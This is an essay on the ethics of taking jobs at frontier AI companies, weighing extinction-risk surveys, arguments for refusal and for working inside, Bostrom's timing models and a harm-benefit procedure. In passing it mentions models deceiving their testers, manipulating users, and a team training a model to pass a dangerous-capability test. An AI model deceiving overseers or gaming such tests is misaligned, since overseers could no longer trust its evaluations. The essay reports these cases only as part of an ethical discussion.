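# When Is It Ethically Permissible to Work at a Frontier AI Company?

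## What the question asks and why it is disputed

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models. These models write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and they increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. In the 2024 revision of its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also counted Meta among the leaders, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. The list changes as companies catch up or fall behind.

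These companies employ many people besides scientists. Researchers design and train the models, and engineers build the software and computing clusters used for training. Security staff protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Policy staff write the company's internal rules and deal with governments. Others sell, market, raise money, recruit or run the offices. 80,000 Hours thinks that the vast majority of these jobs mainly help the company succeed and so bring more powerful AI closer.

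Taking a job at a frontier AI company is a moral choice for anyone who thinks the product could do great harm, and some of the people in charge have said it could. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. An employee who shares this concern works on a project that might, by their own estimate, kill people who never agreed to the risk. The same employee may also believe that working inside the company is the best available way to reduce the danger. Both beliefs can be true at once, which is why the choice is hard even for people who agree about the danger.

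### Permissible, best and blameworthy

People often conflate three questions when they argue about jobs at frontier AI companies: whether taking such a job is permissible, whether it is the best use of the person's career, and whether someone who takes it deserves blame.

An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong, even when something better was available. A security engineer might do more good at a government institute that tests AI models than at Anthropic. On most views of ethics, the engineer may still take the Anthropic job if it wrongs nobody, because people need not spend their lives on the most useful thing they could do. Strict utilitarians disagree. They hold that only the act with the best expected results is right, so taking the less useful job would be wrong.

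Career advice usually addresses which job is best, and the answer depends on the alternatives. 80,000 Hours believes that working at a frontier company is the highest-impact option for some of its readers, but warns that some roles there might be extremely harmful. Even if a job ranks first for impact, that doesn't establish that it is permissible, since many people hold that some acts are wrong even when their total effects are good.

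Blame depends on what a person knew or could have found out, why they acted, and how free they were to do otherwise. Suppose an engineer can see that a new assignment does more harm than good, but takes it because their family's right to stay in the country depends on the job. The engineer may act wrongly and still deserve little blame. So someone can call a job impermissible without accusing everyone who holds it of bad character. Similarly, the fact that the people who do a job are thoughtful and worried does not help show that the job is permissible.

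Nobody knows how AI will turn out, so "permissible" has to mean permissible given the evidence that a person has or could reasonably get. A graduate might ask careful questions, hear that a job consists of safety testing, and accept it, then discover a year later that the results mostly went into making the next model stronger. The graduate did nothing wrong by accepting, but staying is a new decision that has to be judged on the new evidence.

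### Speeding AI up and making it safer

Acceleration means that very powerful AI is built sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. Employees can contribute to it without working on the models themselves. For example, a salesperson who signs a large customer brings in revenue that helps pay for training the next system.

Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. The clearest example is scaling, which means training a larger model on more data with more computing power. 80,000 Hours has the impression that scaling speeds up AI development more than any other kind of technical work, and that adapting finished models or building applications on them speeds it up less.

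Safety work aims to reduce the harm AI models might do. It includes research, risk policy, and security, such as protecting model weights from theft. Alignment is the branch of safety work that tries to make an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer.

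That technique also shows that the categories can fit real jobs badly. It made models easier to control, and because controllable models are more useful, it arguably sped up the whole field. One job can be both safety and capabilities work because safety work is defined by its aim and capabilities work by its effect. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still lowers risk on balance, but acknowledges that it is very controversial which research does.

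### How large people think the risk is

The most cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it published its fourth survey, based on answers from December 2024. In its general form, the survey's question asks how likely it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered one of the question's three versions, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

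These figures cover "disempowerment", in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, as well as extinction, so they do not amount to a 10% chance that everyone dies.

The median doubled from 5% in 2023, but this probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because people like round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents shifts. The mean rose proportionally less, from the 16.2% that Kauk gives for 2023. Respondents also disagreed widely in the 2023 data, where the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

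A bigger worry is that the respondents may not be representative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It thinks staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. Scepticism about the questions may also have kept people away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions presupposed an existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the figures are biased upward.

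In a partial reply, AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the question, and that every version produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. Wording still affected the answers somewhat. In their report on that round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Random assignment can detect the effect of wording, but it can't recover the views of people who never took the survey.

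Other methods give less alarming results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a tournament on existential risk in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That finding is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still be more concerned about something else.

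Some staff give higher estimates of their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was replying to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, which Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The estimate is his own, not Anthropic's, and he calls the risk from today's models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams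 of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because they cover different periods and rest on different conditions. They also come from people who chose to speak. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Nanda and Irving appear in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which approached people through its own contacts and concedes that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Others are concerned too. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, though a signature does not provide a probability estimate.

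Even if people agreed on the number, they could still disagree about whether to take the job. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. The AI Impacts respondents were similarly divided over policy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower pace and 29% the current pace.

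### Harms short of extinction

Even someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero has reasons to ask what a job contributes to. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carry on as they are. That bar is far lower than extinction, and the researchers acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, so these percentages should not be compared directly with those of AI Impacts.

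The most familiar of these harms is misuse, such as when someone uses a model to write malware or help design a weapon. According to NDTV, Anthropic and Google have both disclosed that people have tried to use their models to develop biological weapons.

Surveillance and military use differ from misuse in that the customer may be a government and the system may work as intended. Armed forces are already experimenting with AI for targeting and drone operations. David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). About seven in ten respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey thought authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations warranted substantial or extreme concern.

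More of them worried about manipulation. Portfolio reports that 83% were worried about the spread of false information such as deepfakes and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. A model can also manipulate individual users through flattery, persuasion or deceit in an ordinary conversation.

The last harm is lost work. Even assuming that institutions adopt pragmatic safeguards, the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for each of five risks, one of which is inequality and unemployment.

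The jobs a person finds suspect depend on the harm they have in mind. Someone afraid of extinction will look first at the teams that train models, while someone afraid of surveillance may object more to the sales team that signs the contract. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are all institutions, which leaves open how much of the responsibility passes to a particular employee.

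### Three answers and the tests between them

Some people would refuse any job at a frontier AI company. 80,000 Hours describes, but does not share, the view that work which accelerates AI is never acceptable while nobody has a plan to make it safe. Anyone who holds that view and believes that every job at a frontier company contributes to the acceleration will reject them all. Others, including Nanda, think a job is acceptable only if the work reduces the danger and the person is ready to leave if it stops doing so. A third group treats the job like any other, with the usual duties of honesty and care, either because they find the catastrophic scenarios too unlikely or because they expect AI to do more good than harm. Such optimism is common in the field. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty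 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

The conditional answer is only as good as its conditions. They can be put as a series of tests, running from the general case to the particular person, and a firm no at the first makes the others unnecessary:

1. Can any job at a frontier AI company be permissible, or does the nature of the project rule them all out?
2. Does the good that the job does outweigh its harm, and is outweighing it enough?
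3. Does one employee's contribution count if someone else would do the same work?
4. What does this role mainly bring about, whatever its title?
5. Does this company act responsibly enough to deserve the help?
6. Is the person free enough, in money and in mind, to judge the work honestly and to leave?
7. Has anything happened since the last judgement that should change it?
8. If the answer has become no, should the person object, report the problem or resign?

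## Whether any such job can be permissible

### The case for refusal

Joe Rogero, who writes about the risk of extinction from AI, always says no when software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier AI company. He argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes models more capable and brings superhuman machines closer, and he thinks no company is on track to keep such machines compatible with human life. If both claims are true, an ordinary job there helps bring extinction closer. He holds, as a very strong default, that taking such a job is among the gravest mistakes a person can make.

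Many people who ask the question already plan to do safety research rather than capabilities work, and Rogero aims his argument mainly at them. He doesn't expect the company to force them onto other teams, but he claims that the vast majority of safety work at these companies either enables further scaling or excuses it.

He gives several examples of enabling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots marketable. Scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, relies in his view on building AIs that match or surpass human researchers while alignment is still unsolved. A team can even train its next model to score higher on a test for dangerous abilities. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could suggest ways to make models more efficient. Excusing is harder to define. The idea seems to be that a respected safety team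 helps a company reassure regulators, recruits and its own worried staff, even though nobody has solved the underlying problem.

Anyone can check the first of these two charges by looking at each technique separately, and the answer will vary. A method that makes models follow instructions helps to sell them, while a demonstration that a model deceives its testers probably doesn't. Checking the second charge requires knowing what would have happened without the company's safety staff. If the public or the government would otherwise have stopped the company, the reassurance did great harm. If the company would have gone ahead anyway with less care, the reassurance changed little. Rogero doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

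He acknowledges that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have produced landmark alignment studies and a significant share of the world's interpretability work. But far more effort goes into making AI powerful, and he expects that if a result can advance capabilities, a company will use it that way. In his view, one more researcher would not improve the odds much, and one more conscientious employee would not change the company's course. That employee would have to win influence, keep their own judgement intact, push against commercial incentives and survive the backlash. He has similar doubts about joining to blow the whistle later.

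His test is whether a company could notice that its safety efforts were failing, and would then stop scaling until it understood more. He thinks every major company fails it. His case for refusing these jobs would therefore weaken if a company adopted a believable stopping rule and kept to it. He directs people to other work on the same problem, in policy, technical governance or independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. He tells them to avoid any organisation that is explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

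Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks nobody should join the AI industry, even to improve it from within. No reform inside a company would remove his objections. He regards the whole industry as evil and reckless, and he sees no serious reason to believe that humans can keep a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, aligned over the long term. If they can't, safety research at a company building one only gives people false confidence. The premise that they can't is much stronger than Rogero's claim that nobody has a workable plan today. Miller supports it by saying that he has never seen a serious thinker make a principled argument that long-term alignment is possible. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that long-term alignment is impossible.

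### The comparison with tobacco

Miller set out his view in reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, in which Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urges people who fear AI to speak plainly. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the most that other guests dared to suggest was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. Miller answered that people should be equally plain in their moral judgements and should stigmatise those who work in the AI industry, including its safety staff.

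An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities objected that working at an AI company requires a smaller failure of moral character than working at a tobacco company, even if it can have much worse effects. Miller replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. He thinks AI workers feel morally superior mainly because society has stigmatised tobacco for decades but has not yet stigmatised AI.

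Tobacco kills people every year, but the AI deaths may never happen, so the comparison should weight them by their probability. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or ten years of tobacco deaths. A 10% chance amounts to a century of them. Miller's point therefore holds even for someone with a fairly low estimate of the risk. But the comparison leaves out the lives that AI might save. It also compares whole industries, so it doesn't help to decide whether a safety researcher at an AI company is right to claim that they are making the product less deadly.

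The employee conceded that for someone who shared Miller's beliefs about the danger, a typical job at an AI company would be a worse moral failure than a job in tobacco, but objected to judging staff by beliefs they don't hold. The employee thinks their own work reduces existential risk, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. Another participant replied that ignorance doesn't cancel responsibility. In their example, someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still owes something to the people it robbed.

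The employee and the other participant may both be right, because the employee was defending people's characters and the other participant was talking about what those people are responsible for. A sincere belief that the work helps may excuse a person without making the job permissible. But employees whose chief executives have warned of extinction can't easily claim that they didn't know about the risk.

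### Working inside a harmful institution

Joe Carlsmith accepts most of what Rogero believes about the danger, but in late 2025 he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes it. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying the entire future of the human species, and that Anthropic might be the company that does it. In his opinion, no developer has a plan that a prudent and coordinated civilisation would accept. The most promising plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have AI systems short of superintelligence solve the alignment problem very quickly. He also thinks that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk on everyone.

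He nevertheless believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A frontier company is unusually able to publish research on alarming behaviour in the most capable models, or to establish safety practices that the rest of the industry might adopt. He thinks the value of such work outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that a fair comparison has to include what all its staff would otherwise be doing. He says he is less sure of this than he would like.

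Carlsmith also argues, more generally, that even if Anthropic's existence made the world worse overall, this wouldn't settle whether he, or any other particular person, may work there.

Carlsmith begins with consequences. Someone who knows nothing else about a job should expect that taking it will help the institution do more of what it already does. If the institution's work is harmful, the help its accountants and engineers provide is harmful by default too. Carlsmith considers this the main consequence-based reason to stay away from a harmful institution.

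The default can fail, however, because a particular job may do good even when the organisation does more harm than good overall. A doctor at a cruel prison, for example, probably helps it stay open, but the prisoners may be far better off for the doctor's presence. Whether the benefit to them outweighs the help to the prison depends on the details. Carlsmith adds that anyone making such a judgement should adjust for bias and uncertainty.

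Even if the doctor does more good than harm, he or she may still break a moral rule. If the guards ask which prisoners are strong enough to survive torture, many people would say that the doctor must refuse, even if cooperating would save lives. Philosophers call a theory deontological if it contains rules that can forbid an act despite its good results. A job at a frontier AI company might likewise reduce the danger and still break a rule, such as one against helping to impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

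Carlsmith doesn't work out an answer to this last question. He reports a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies, and gives Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez of Anthropic as examples. If he is right about them, the rule "never work at a net-negative institution" is false as stated, since one exception refutes it. But this argument won't persuade someone who thinks Hubinger should resign. It also rests on his intuition about people he knows and was about to join, the kind of judgement that bias affects most easily. And an exception for Hubinger doesn't extend to the rest of the company, so a salesperson there needs a separate justification.

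Some people argue that anyone worried about AI should focus on restraint, meaning slowing or halting its development, and should do this work outside the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that research. He also thinks a company can itself promote restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting good regulation. Rogero would presumably answer that independent groups can do much of the research without strengthening a company that is trying to build AGI. The two disagree more about where a worried person should work than about what work is needed.

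### The prisoner's dilemma argument

Carlsmith thinks the only viable kind of justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it anyway. People who favour refusal often reply that everyone in a race reasons this way, and that this reasoning keeps the race going.

The reply is that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In a two-company version, each company would most like to race while the other slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Whatever the other company does, each does better by racing, so both race and get their third choice when they could have had their second. The moral argument is that each company should act as it wishes all developers would, and slow down, and that employees should do the same by withholding their labour.

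Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks this misdescribes the situation. He is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder and has a large financial stake in the company through her. He told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he was not exactly a neutral party. He also said that these ties affected his choice of job, because nobody would see him as independent even if he worked at a nonprofit. His confidence in Anthropic therefore deserves less weight, but his argument about the race doesn't depend on trusting him.

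In 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky accepts the moral principle for cases such as littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks alike held back. He denies that AI is such a case, because too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may not care. In the ranking above, such a company would prefer everyone racing to everyone slowing down, so there is no bargain that both sides prefer and therefore no dilemma. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He thinks that if everyone who shared his fears kept away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the overall result would be bad. He compares the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where a person who fights back has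 not betrayed an agreement with the tigers.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Under some theories, a person should consider both what their own act would cause and what would follow if everyone who reasons the same way made the same choice. This gives a worried company an extra reason to slow down if its rivals reason as it does. Developers who will continue regardless don't reason that way, so the company's restraint is no sign that they will slow down too. Carlsmith mentions that a theory could instead recommend the policy these developers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

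Karnofsky's reply works well against an argument based on correlated choices and less well against one based on fairness. The fact that some people will litter whatever others do doesn't entitle everyone else to litter. Fighting tigers, unlike littering, protects people, so the reply also depends on the claim that people are safer with a careful company at the frontier than without one. Karnofsky believes this, partly because such a company can develop cheap safety measures for its rivals to copy. The tiger analogy also leaves out bystanders. A company that joins the race creates some of the danger itself, like a camper whose shots at the tigers might hit people in the next tent.

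Rogero thinks the most reckless developer sets the pace of the race, and concludes that a conscientious employee can't slow it down from inside. But if he is right about the pace, a careful company that follows behind may not speed the race up much either. It does more damage if its success pushes the leader to go faster, as critics of Anthropic believe Anthropic's success does.

*Devil's Advocate*, an essay whose author shares Soares's fears but wants more conscientious people in the companies, describes three possible outcomes if such people stayed away. If few others have the necessary skills, progress will slow. If the field falls below a critical mass of contributors, progress may fail entirely. If the field already has enough people, the work will continue with less thoughtful staff. Karnofsky guesses that something close to the third would happen, but he offers no calculation. The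 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development are at least a sign that worried staff in different companies can act together, though the letter doesn't show whether their employers would follow.

The argument that "others will race anyway" may also excuse too much, since nearly every developer can point to someone more reckless. Carlsmith sees this problem and mentions the person who says others will build it anyway but really just wants to be part of the action. If every company relies on this excuse, none will find out whether the others would have stopped.

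The excuse is more defensible in a narrow form, and at most it shows that a careful company need not stop while others continue. It gives the company no reason to oppose an agreement that would bind everyone, and Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready to support the right kind of agreement. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race even if others don't.

The argument also does not justify every job. Suppose several governments were developing biological weapons and refused to stop. A scientist could cite this as a good reason to work on vaccines, but few people would accept it as a reason to help a somewhat more careful government build the weapons first. Safety researchers can argue that their work resembles the vaccine work. Someone who trains larger models has to argue that keeping this particular company at the frontier protects people, which is much harder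 to establish.

### When the risk looks small or delay looks costly

Most of this dispute assumes that the catastrophic scenarios are plausible. Someone who finds them far-fetched can conclude that working at a frontier AI company needs no special justification, though its employees still have the same duties as those of any large technology company, such as refusing to take part in fraud or unlawful surveillance.

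People who hold this view may find absolute objections to AI puzzling. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that such an objection could be reasonable and asks whether it is. That is a fair question for anyone who refuses on the basis of a rule, because they have to explain why AI differs from other technologies with mixed effects. If their explanation is that AI might kill everyone, the rule depends on an estimate of risk after all. The question is less of a problem for Rogero, who relies on predictions from the start.

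The risk would have to be very small for the job to count as ordinary on that ground alone. Forecasters who are much less worried than Carlsmith still put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which amounts to about 250 million expected deaths at the world's current population. Someone who accepts that figure also needs to believe that the benefits are very large. Someone who thinks the figure is close to zero may be right, but they should have some idea why so many AI researchers disagree.

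Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work warned of extinction from AI, has argued in detail that the benefits could be large enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing, so waiting also means that people die who might have been saved.

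His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would fall to about 33%. Either figure marks only the point at which a launch would stop raising average life expectancy. The model ignores other things that matter, such as how the risks and benefits differ between old and young people, which Bostrom takes up later in the paper.

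Bostrom also models delay, since the real choice is more often between launching sooner and launching later. In the model, safety research reduces the risk over time, while people go on dying of other causes. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes the danger and slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting. The best delay is longer if people value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by shifting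 the work to less scrupulous developers or into the military.

This case depends heavily on what a delay would achieve. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or three quarters of one percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then, counting only people alive now, a year's delay would save more lives than it loses in expectation if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Someone who thinks a year of careful work would lower that chance by two points should want the delay, even if they accept everything else in Bostrom's approach.

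The most serious limitation of Bostrom's models is that they leave out future generations. Extinction would prevent all the lives that might otherwise have followed, and anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept far longer delays. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. A critic in that discussion expected people to quote the surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration anyway.

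The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's models generally give older people more reason than younger ones to want an early launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, is afraid that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including young and healthy people who, as Bostrom agrees, would do better to wait longer. He also says his analysis does not by itself imply particular policies, and it implies even less about particular jobs. It does give an employee a reason to doubt that acceleration is always harmful, but the employee would still have to show that going faster at their company, with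 its current precautions, is good for the people exposed to the risk.

### Where the three views part

Rogero and Carlsmith both think the danger is extreme and that nobody has an adequate plan, so a new survey of extinction estimates would do little to bring them together. They disagree about whether safety work inside a frontier company reduces the danger on balance. It would help to know how often safety findings have delayed or changed a model, whether rivals have adopted the methods, and how much of the research went into making products more capable. Someone who accepted such jobs conditionally but came to think the work served mainly as cover for the company would have a reason to reject them, even if their estimate of the risk stayed the same.

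That evidence would not persuade someone who thinks it wrong to join a reckless project even to improve it. The prison doctor is a better test of their view. If the doctor may take the job, working for a harmful institution isn't always wrong, and the objection has to rest on something specific to AI companies. One possible difference is that AI company staff help create the threat they hope to contain, while the doctor did not build the prison.

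Those who see the job as ordinary disagree with both groups about how large the risk is or how much harm waiting would do. If they rely on a low estimate of the risk, stronger evidence of danger should move them towards setting conditions. If they rely on the harm of waiting, much depends on how quickly they expect safety research to progress, and even more on whether the interests of people not yet born count.

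Beliefs about rival developers affect the first two views differently. If most rivals would slow down together, a careful company loses its best excuse for racing, and its employees lose the justification that depended on that excuse. If the rivals would never slow down, refusing to work there will not stop the race, but a person's objection to taking part still stands.

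## Weighing the good a job does against its harm

Even if the prison doctor acts rightly, that case doesn't show how to judge other jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* offers a method, but its main worked example is finance, so readers have to adapt the method to AI companies.

The article rejects "do no harm" as a rule for choosing a career, because every career does some harm. A doctor who practises for long enough may well make a mistake that kills a patient, but it isn't wrong to become a doctor. By default, the article still advises against jobs whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the overall benefits seem larger, and it explains when an exception might be justified.

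### The procedure

Someone who worries that a job is harmful could be in any of four situations:

- The job does more harm than good, like killing three people to save one. Everyone agrees that they should refuse it.
- The job does more good than harm but breaks a moral rule, like killing one person and using the organs to save five. It may well be impermissible.
- The job does more good than harm, and the harm is of a kind that the good can justify, like telling a lie to save three lives. It is permissible, though a better job may be available.
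- The job isn't harmful after all. It is permissible, and again the only question is whether something better is available.

The hard part is telling a broken rule from a justified harm. 80,000 Hours suggests these steps:

1. Add up the benefits and the harms, including indirect ones. If the benefits aren't larger, refuse.
2. If the benefits are about 100 times larger, and this is highly certain, they plausibly override the moral rules. People who care mainly about consequences might accept 10 times, while people with stricter rules might require more than 1,000.
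3. If the ratio is between 1 and 100, ask whether the job uses harm as a means to the good result, whether the people it harms have not consented, whether it exploits one group, and whether it is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it is probably best to refuse, though this still depends on the situation.

Only benefits that would not have happened otherwise count, so the answer depends partly on who else would take the job. The figure of 100 is only the organisation's rough impression of what moral philosophers think. Using it also requires knowing how large the benefit and the harm are, which people rarely do.

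In the finance case, a person earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to a malaria charity. The article estimates that the donation does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, and that the job costs the economy about $70,000. The ratio of good to harm is more than 50, which is high but not clearly high enough to override moral rules, so the details of the job matter. Trading against wealthy investors who understand the risks seems acceptable, but selling people mortgages while hiding the risk that they can't repay them does not, however much the seller gives to charity.

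### Reasons for caution

80,000 Hours gives several reasons to hesitate even when a job's benefits seem to outweigh its harms. The job may violate someone's rights. It may also do hidden harm by damaging the person's reputation, character, motivation or career prospects, or by making such jobs more acceptable to people who won't use them for good. The concern about career prospects doesn't apply well to AI, because it is based on the idea that harmful industries tend to shrink. Acceptability is a more relevant concern, since a respected safety researcher who joins a frontier company may make it easier for that company to recruit people for capabilities work.

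The estimate of the benefits is also probably too high, because someone who compares many jobs and picks the one with the best estimate will tend to pick one they have overestimated. According to the article, people who did harm for a supposed greater good have a terrible record, and anyone who stands to gain money or status from a job should be especially suspicious of their own reasoning.

Another reason is moral uncertainty, or not knowing which theory of ethics is correct. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers cited in the article, 26% leaned towards deontology, 24% towards consequentialism and 18% towards virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. The other 32% gave other answers. A person who thinks only results matter should therefore allow for a real chance of being wrong, and avoid a job that other theories condemn. This advice works best when they have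 another good option, because if refusing the job would leave many people in danger, some theories will condemn the refusal too.

The last reason is that a similar but harmless job often exists. For example, a person who wants to study dangerous behaviour in AI models might be able to do so at an independent research group.

These reasons overlap with the procedure, which already counts hidden harms in its first step and checks for some rights violations in its third. Someone who applies the procedure and then subtracts more for the same harms counts them twice. The doubts about the estimate and about ethical theory are a separate consideration, because they concern how far to trust the result.

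### The moral rules behind the ratios

A consequentialist would take any job with a ratio above 1 if nothing better were available. Most other people want a larger margin, partly because they distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) discusses a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a driver hurrying along a narrow path to save five people from the tide meets someone who can't get out of the way in time. Most people think she must not run that person over, even though the five will drown. Perhaps this is because doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm, but that explanation also needs the principle that a harm weighs more than a benefit of the same size, since by driving on she would actively save five lives.

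A second distinction is between harm that someone intends, as an end or as a means, and harm that they merely foresee. The doctrine of double effect holds that intended harm is harder to justify, and MacAskill's *Doing Harm Through Law?* applies this to careers. A surgeon who kills one patient for organs to save five others intends the harm, because the plan depends on using that patient's body. A pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to shorten a war merely foresees that civilians nearby will die, because the plan would work just as well if they all escaped. Even when harm is merely foreseen, the benefit must be well above the harm. MacAskill doubts that the pilot may kill 100 civilians to save 101.

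Many AI employees can use this distinction. If a security engineer's work also helps the company build models faster, the extra speed contributes nothing to the protection she is trying to provide. The case is less clear for someone who helps train the company's most powerful model so that the company can influence its rivals. That influence depends on the model being powerful, not on its being dangerous, but it may be impossible with present methods to build a powerful model that isn't dangerous.

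A good motive isn't enough to make a harm a side effect in the morally relevant sense, since people can tell themselves almost anything about why they took a job. *Contractualism and risk imposition* discusses a principle that concerns the aims an act is consistent with, rather than the person's actual intentions. Under this principle, an observer could ask whether the engineer's daily work makes sense as an attempt to protect people, whatever she says her motives are.

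Most people who accept such rules also think that a benefit above some threshold justifies breaking them. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the standard example that killing one person to save three is wrong, but killing one to save billions is permissible.

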